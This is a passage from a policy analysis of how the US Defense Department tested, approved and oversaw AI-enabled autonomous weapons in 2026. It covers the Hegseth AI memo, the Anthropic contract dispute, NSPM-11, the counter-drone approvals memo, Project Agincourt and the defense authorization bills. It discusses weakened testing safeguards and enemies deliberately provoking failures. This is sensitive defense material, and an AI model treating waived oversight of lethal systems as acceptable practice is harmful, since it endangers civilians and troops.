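- **Measurable requirements for the learned component**, written before the contract. Four of the ten reported no requirements aligned with the tenets.
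- **Contract rights to run, record and inspect the model and its training data.** The Air Force reported opaque models, and five out of five weapon programs fell short on intellectual property planning.
- **A count of testers who understand machine learning, and posts for more.** The department has yet to assign responsibility for identifying its AI workforce, and seven of the ten responsible AI posts were vacant.
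- **Shared test tools, including on classified networks, and a council that meets on a schedule.** Four components had problems that more collaboration could have eased while the council was inactive.
- **Money for ranges and simulators that does not depend on one program.** The Navy had no successor planned for its self-defense test ship.
- **Independent oversight chosen by risk as well as cost**, with evaluators who have the expertise and rank to challenge a program. DOT&E covered 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, and its staff reported gaps in electronic warfare.

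The contract rights are the most urgent for any particular weapon. The department can hire evaluators or repair a range after a program has begun, although doing so late is less useful. But if it signs a contract that does not include access to the training data, it may later have to buy that access from the only company that can sell it.

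## Pressure to field quickly, and what it does to the requirements

Negotiating over training data before signing a contract delays fielding. Most other safeguards also take time, whether they involve a second simulator, a winter's worth of images or a study of operators. In 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a series of orders meant to reduce that time. Some shorten an approval or move it to another official, while others keep the approval unchanged but give the officials who grant it a reason to hurry.

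### The case for speed

Fielding a defensive system late can also kill people. In January 2024, an enemy drone killed three American soldiers at an outpost in Jordan. Suppose drones kill two people a month across a group of bases, and a new interceptor would prevent half of those deaths. Six more months of testing would then mean six more deaths. Suppose also that the interceptor might have a hidden flaw that would kill 20 people, and that the testing is sure to find it. The delay saves lives on average only if the chance of such a flaw is above 30 percent.

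Test results also go out of date when opponents adapt within weeks. Suppose the imagined munition's recognizer initially finds 90 percent of armored vehicles, the enemy changes its camouflage every six weeks, and each change lowers that rate by 10 percentage points. After six months of testing, the enemy has changed its camouflage four times and the recognizer finds only 50 percent. A unit that got the munition immediately and retrained it after each change might do better, despite starting with less test evidence.

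Finally, use in war yields data that no test range can provide. The munition's safety case is weakest where it depends on images of a future battlefield, and the best place to collect those images is on that battlefield.

These arguments have support outside the department. In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticized the department for its "lagging pace" in buying innovative technology and for being slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields.

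But each argument depends on testing or careful records. Officials cannot weigh six lives against a 30 percent chance of a flaw until they have at least a rough estimate of that chance from testing. A model that developers retrain every six weeks still needs a test, but one that can be finished in days. Combat data helps only if someone records it, and a reconnaissance drone could collect many of the same images without attacking anything.

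The department could also field a weapon in stages. If it equipped one base in ten at first, a flaw common to every interceptor would do roughly a tenth of the harm before anyone noticed it. The other bases would have to wait for results from real use, rather than for a perfect test.

### Replicator's deadline

Replicator, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, was the department's first large attempt to field autonomous systems by a deadline. She promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems in several domains within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. She did not ask for an exemption from Directive 3000.09.

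By August 2025, when the 24 months ended, the department had received hundreds of systems, according to press reports. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that some were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build in the planned numbers. The department also had trouble finding software that could coordinate drones from different manufacturers. It moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

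Replicator got some systems to troops much sooner than a traditional program would have. However, the shortfall reportedly resulted from problems with production, cost, reliability and software, which removing an approval would not have fixed. The program's goal also counted only deliveries, so a drone could count toward it even if it could not recognize a target in snow.

The department had also started Replicator 2 under Hegseth's predecessor. Air University's *Austin Signs New Strategy for Countering Effects of Unmanned Systems* describes it as a defense against small aerial systems. Hegseth later made counter-drone weapons the subject of his most detailed order on approvals.

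### The January 2026 AI memo

Hegseth made speed the general rule in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memo he signed on January 9. He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what its developers and users intend. This rule is too broad to apply to every system. It may be right for software that drafts supply requests, where a clerk can fix a mistake in ten minutes, but it does not help an official judge a recognizer whose mistakes can kill people.

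The memo lists test and evaluation, certification and authorities to operate among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It orders the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. Hegseth said in a January speech, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that the department would treat barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

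A great deal of what protects people from a bad recognizer is non-statutory. On a plain reading, the board could waive:

- the independent test images in Manual 5000.101;
- the accreditation of a simulator;
- the safety tasks in Military Standard 882E;
- the department's own procedure for legal review, although no waiver could make an unlawful weapon lawful.

It could not waive the operational tests that federal law requires of major programs before full-rate production. But the hypothetical munition could stay below the thresholds for a major program, and then few of its testing requirements would come from statute.

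Directive 3000.09 lets only the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review, for urgent military need, and a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of such a waiver. The January memo does not address whether the board could waive the review instead, or whether the department would then have to notify Congress. The under secretary who sets up the board also oversees developmental testing, so the same person could be responsible for a safeguard and for removing it.

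Under the memo, the department must also deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. This applies more to general-purpose models that might help a staff plan attacks than to the munition's recognizer. In 30 days, testers can automatically run a new model through thousands of stored questions, but they can hardly recruit officers, train them on the model and measure how often they accept its mistakes. The deadline therefore favors automated tests and leaves little time for tests with human users, which matter most if the safeguard is a person.

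The way the department measures AI projects adds to the pressure. Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must rank them by speed and impact, and track how fast its main projects deploy. The memo sets no matching measure of errors, so a project will drop in the ranking if its manager spends three months finding a flaw, but not if the manager never looks.

However, parts of the memo could help testers. Any official who refuses a data request from the CDAO must justify the refusal within seven days, which could help evaluators get classified images of enemy vehicles. Programs must require contractors to document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect its own software, and a government test team could use the same documents. One of the memo's seven leading projects is meant to improve simulation.

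### The dispute with Anthropic

The memo also directed acquisition officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services within 180 days. This led to a public fight with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the department responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can bar a company from defense work, and Anthropic sued.

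Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. The department replied that it had no intention of using AI for weapons without human involvement, and that a vendor should not decide which lawful military operations its product may support. It added that commanders could not plan around a tool whose supplier might object in the middle of a war.

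The department is right that a contract term is a crude way to control weapons. It bars a whole category of uses, even those where tests might show that the model works. Another company may also sell a similar model without the term. Voters can also hold a government responsible for its wars more easily than they can a software company.

But "lawful" is a much weaker requirement than "tested". No law sets a maximum rate of mistaken attacks, so a use can be legal even if nobody knows how often the model makes mistakes. Department policy is supposed to fill that gap, but the January memo lets officials waive much of it. Anthropic had a commercial reason to call its model reliable, which makes its warning more credible. An official deciding whether to put such a model in a weapon should want the evidence behind the warning, however the contract dispute ends. The department could ask for it by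 requiring vendors to disclose known failures and test results in return for unrestricted lawful use.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April, the Joint Staff revised its doctrine on how US forces choose their targets. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg News, which obtained a copy. The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions, and envisions a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

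The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A department official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official's account of current practice and the chapter can both be accurate, since the chapter describes a possible future.

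As reported, the doctrine doesn't shorten any approval. Moving a person from initiating attacks to monitoring them should increase the evidence an official needs. Suppose the munition's operator is busy during 40 percent of alarms and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the false alarms she examines. If she must approve each attack, 100 false alarms lead to 6 mistaken attacks, because the munition doesn't attack while she is busy. If the munition attacks unless she objects, they lead to 46, because it also attacks on the 40 false alarms she doesn't examine.

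Existing requirements reflect some of this difference. Under Standard 882E, a recognizer whose targets are attacked unless someone objects needs more safety work than one whose targets an operator must confirm. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that selects and engages targets while a person watches is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review unless it is exempt. A service that followed the doctrine's vision would therefore have to do more work under the current rules, which gives it a reason to want them changed.

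### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

That change may already be under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, ordered the directive rewritten within 90 days. No updated text had appeared publicly by early December. The new version is meant to keep pace with AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's own policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum doesn't itself remove any part of the directive.

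The presidential policy also requires agencies to use rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and to assure that all AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance even outside its intended operating conditions, whereas the 2023 directive requires only robustness according to design requirements. Shaya's radar networks, which lost most of their accuracy on unfamiliar ground, would have trouble meeting the presidential definition unless officials set the required level of performance very low.

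The memorandum also ordered standardized test methods within 120 days and a plan that includes an AI test range. Both could speed up fielding more than a waiver would, because programs could use them instead of developing their own. The test methods were due in early October, but the memorandum does not require officials to publish them.

Another provision bars companies from being able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This follows from the Anthropic dispute, but it also protects test evidence. If a vendor could update a model after testing, the results would describe a model no longer in use. The text on ending contracts targets companies with a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy, and lets agencies grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. Crowell & Moring's *National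 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads it more broadly, as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter a week later. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that US forces could lose access to bases in an allied country if an incident happened there. An enemy might therefore cause such an incident on purpose by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He asked Hegseth six questions, including whether the department had assessed this danger and how it would prevent friendly fire.

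The possibility that an enemy will deliberately cause an incident changes what counts as an acceptable failure rate. If an enemy needs the munition to hit only one school bus, the average failure rate over thousands of flights is a poor measure of the risk. Testers would have to look for the worst mistake an opponent can provoke, as in DARPA's red-team exercises.

Other critics objected to the memorandum more broadly. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, accused the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

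The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum gives the administration's reply that AI can protect troops and make strikes more precise, and that fielded systems must be robust and controllable, with commanders accountable for how forces use them. Gallego was criticizing a rewrite that nobody outside the department had seen, so his concern was haste, not any specific change. Revising a directive in 90 days is feasible if officials mainly clarify it, for example by updating its definitions without an overhaul, as Just Security recommends. It is much less feasible if they have to work out how to test systems that the current manual does not cover.

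### Counting delay as a risk

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 28 covers approval in more detail than the other 2026 orders. Supervised interceptors that defend a staffed base against drones are already exempt from the senior review, so the memo speeds up most of the remaining approvals. A spokesperson for the department's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

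Under the memo, approval authorities must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. ExecutiveGov reports that an official who rejects a request must send the task force a signed explanation. If an authority does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office. Vincent reports that in the corrected copy, dated November 5, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

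Counting delay as a risk is sound. An official who considers only the harm a weapon might do will reject too many weapons, because nobody blames her for a drone attack that an interceptor she rejected would have stopped. Nothing is approved automatically if she misses the 30-day limit, so she can still ask for more evidence if she is prepared to explain why.

The weakness is that the published accounts describe these written explanations only for refusals. An official who doubts a learned recognizer has to sign a statement of her doubts and send it to an organization whose job is to field such weapons. If she approves the recognizer, nobody asks her to write down why she thinks the weapon will not fire at a medical helicopter. A signed statement for approvals, giving the error rate she relied on and the conditions it came from, would take her perhaps an hour and would remove most of the imbalance.

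### Reusing approvals and granting interim ones

When another service or federal agency has cleared a component, configuration, use case or test result, the memo requires approvers to use that documentation to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat. Such reuse is overdue for much of an interceptor. If the Army has shown that a fuze will not explode when dropped, the Navy does not need to repeat the test, and a second cybersecurity review of the same radio adds nothing useful.

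It works less well for the recognizer, because commanders who face the same threat may operate in very different surroundings. Suppose a recognizer mistakes 1 in 1,000 birds and ordinary aircraft for a hostile drone. At a desert base where 50 of these pass each day, it raises a false alarm about once every 20 days. At a coastal base where 5,000 pass each day, mostly gulls, it raises about five a day. The error rate itself may also be higher at the coastal base if the training images included few gulls.

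Approvers can reuse earlier evidence and still question it. Under the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, they are to use "relevant" earlier approvals and test data for "comparable" decisions. The coastal base could accept the earlier evidence on the warhead and radio, then run the recognizer with firing disabled. About 3,000 birds and aircraft without a false alarm would support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000, if the sightings were independent. The base would collect that many in a day, but a single flock of gulls in the same light provides little independent evidence, so a few weeks would be better and still much faster than a new test program.

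The memo also tells approvers to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing shows low or manageable risk. This resembles the staged licenses Tate and colleagues proposed, and it is probably the memo's best idea for learned components. A base could let the interceptor fire for 90 days, only in daylight and away from the runway, while logging all the recognizer's inputs. At 50 objects a day, that would yield 4,500 observations. If they were independent and included no false alarms, they could support a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 1,500.

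ExecutiveGov describes interim approvals as a way for operators to use systems while officials complete longer-term documentation. New evidence from use can justify widening the license at the end of the 90 days, but if the documentation only reformats old results, the interim approval becomes permanent on the basis of a weaker test. The published accounts also do not define "manageable". After 60 live engagements without a mistake, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 5 percent. A 5 percent failure rate may be manageable for an interceptor that drops a net over an empty field but not for one that explodes above a town.

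The information that lawyers need for their 10-day review of an interceptor with a learned recognizer should include its error rates at the kind of site where troops will use it. Lawyers who insist on these figures can meet the deadline without lowering the standard, because the 10 days begin only when the figures arrive.

### What counts as a material change

The rule on weapons safety is the most troublesome for learned components. According to the announcement, once a system has passed its safety review, a service will not repeat the review for an identical configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". The published accounts do not define a material change. An official could reasonably decide that a retrained model is a new configuration, so the ban on repeating the review does not apply, but a contractor could answer that the hardware is identical and that retraining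 is routine maintenance.

The contractor's view would be a mistake, because a retrained model may fail in cases that the old one handled correctly. But the opposite view, that each retraining requires a whole new safety review, would make it impossible to keep up with an enemy who adapts in weeks. It is more sensible to ask which part of the old evidence the change affects:

| Change | Effect on explosive safety | Effect on recognition | Sensible response |
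|---|---|---|---|
| New fuze | Possible | None | Repeat the explosive safety review |
| Retraining on winter images | None | Likely | Run both versions on the same fresh images and retest where they differ |
| Compressing the model for a cheaper processor | None | Possible | Make the same comparison on the new processor |
| Moving from a desert base to a coastal one | Small | Likely | Run the recognizer at the new base with firing disabled |
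| Friendly troops start flying a drone that looks like the enemy's | None | Likely | Test on images of that drone before it flies near the base |

In the last two rows, the interceptor itself is unchanged. A new theater leaves the system and configuration the same, and many officials would say the use case is still "defend a base from small drones". The rule then forbids repeating the review unless someone argues that different surroundings are a material change. They should count as one, because a change of surroundings alone can ruin a recognizer's accuracy, as it did in Shaya's experiment.

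The rule is also partly circular, because it permits a new review only if a change creates a new risk, but people usually need to test a learned component to find out whether it has. A short screening test after every retraining or move would solve this, as long as the services do not treat it as a forbidden repeat of the review. The task force adopted standard testing guidelines for counter-drone technology in March and could add such a test to them.

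According to the announcement, the memo doesn't change the rules on operational use of counter-drone weapons or authorize violations of law or compromises of safety. Based on published accounts, it also doesn't exempt the interceptors from Directive 3000.09's testing section, which applies even to weapons that need no senior review. Hegseth wrote in the corrected copy that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. It is unclear whether he would count the testing section as one of those restrictions.

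### Project Agincourt

Two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out the schedule on November 30. They plan to confer with Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, nominate a commander by January 7 and have an initial capability by October 1, 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

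In an October letter that MeriTalk quotes, West and Strasiser promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The department would decide which systems to buy in quantity based on the results of competitions, exercises and combat. This is a better standard than a successful demonstration by the manufacturer, and commanders would get weapons that other units have used.

It also means that some of the evidence needed for approval comes only after approval. Under Directive 3000.09, combat use counts as fielding, even for a prototype, so the imagined munition would need its senior review before the first combat use that was supposed to show whether it works. Without that review, the people near its first targets would be taking part in the test. Combat reports may also record destroyed vehicles more reliably than mistaken attacks, since the site might not be visited afterward.

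A competition can make the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 companies each enter a drone that hits its target 70 percent of the time, and each drone gets 10 attempts. There is about a 96 percent chance that at least one of them will hit nine or ten times. Officials who select that drone will think they have bought a weapon that hits 90 percent of the time or more, when it is no better than the others. They can avoid this by giving the winner a new set of trials and using only those results to estimate its hit rate.

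The project also moves responsibility for testing. According to National Law Review, the office for unmanned systems that leads the project would handle developmental testing, while a joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment. These groups may know the technology better than the services' older test agencies, and their operators would give quick feedback. But both groups exist to get autonomous systems into use, which makes an outside evaluator more necessary, and DOT&E has lost much of its staff.

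None of this repeals the directive or the tests that Congress requires, but deadlines create pressure to field quickly. In October, the Army's acting secretary ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, breaching systems and "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. Replicator gives reason to expect that some of these systems will arrive late, and that their timing will depend on the parts nobody can speed up, such as reliable software.

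### The bills in Congress

The Senate and House each wrote provisions on autonomy into their versions of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. A law would matter because neither the Barrier Removal Board nor a rewritten directive could remove what it requires. The main differences are:

| Subject | Senate committee bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Puts a review process like the directive's into law | Tells the department to update its policy and consider many of the same issues |
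| Testing | Requires DOT&E to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies | Gives less detail; the committee's version adds a framework for deploying AI models rapidly |
| Incidents | Creates a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Creates a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Robotics command | Authorizes one, with its own budget line and operational test authority | No matching provision |

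Liang describes the House text as more deferential to the department. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, similarly finds the House generally more favorable to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. The incident programs are the closest match. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House program would cover AI systems from development through operation. Liang says the Senate repository would include near misses, which would capture warnings like Patriot's misclassifications in testing. The Senate text would also require weapons to record their target selection data and logic, giving investigators records to examine.

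Much of the Senate text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. As introduced, the bill is stricter than the directive in some respects. The first review would come before prototyping, or before formal development if there is no prototype. DOT&E would have to ensure adequate testing regardless of a program's acquisition route or whether it is on the oversight list, so the cheap munition would be covered. The owning service would also have to watch for changes in the operational environment that require more testing, so it could not ignore a move to a new theater.

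It is looser in other respects. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would conduct both reviews, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the second, whereas the directive requires three officials to approve each time. An approval would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". If a retrained recognizer counts as substantially similar, the munition could go through dozens of versions on one approval. The term "material change" in the counter-drone memo leaves the same gap.

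The bill exempts supervised defensive weapons from its general policy, and its testing duty covers only systems to which that policy applies. A counter-drone interceptor could therefore fall outside the bill's testing rules, although the directive's rules would still apply for as long as the department keeps them. Another exception covers weapons that no human continuously monitors, if the Secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objects within 30 days. That is the right comparison to make, but Congress would need the test data to evaluate it in that time.

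Giving the robotics command its own operational test authority raises the same concern as Project Agincourt, because the organization that promotes the weapons would also test them. DOT&E's duty under the Senate text would partly offset that concern if the office had enough people to carry it out.

The House passed its version of the bill on July 22. The Senate never debated its own version, because a July 14 vote to begin debate failed, and the two chambers turned to negotiating a compromise. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with defense spending, which would tie the rules on autonomous weapons to a much larger argument about money.

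In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee had shown signs of doubt about the new command. Negotiators had not yet published a final text. If this Congress ends in January without passing one, both versions lapse and the next Congress must start again.
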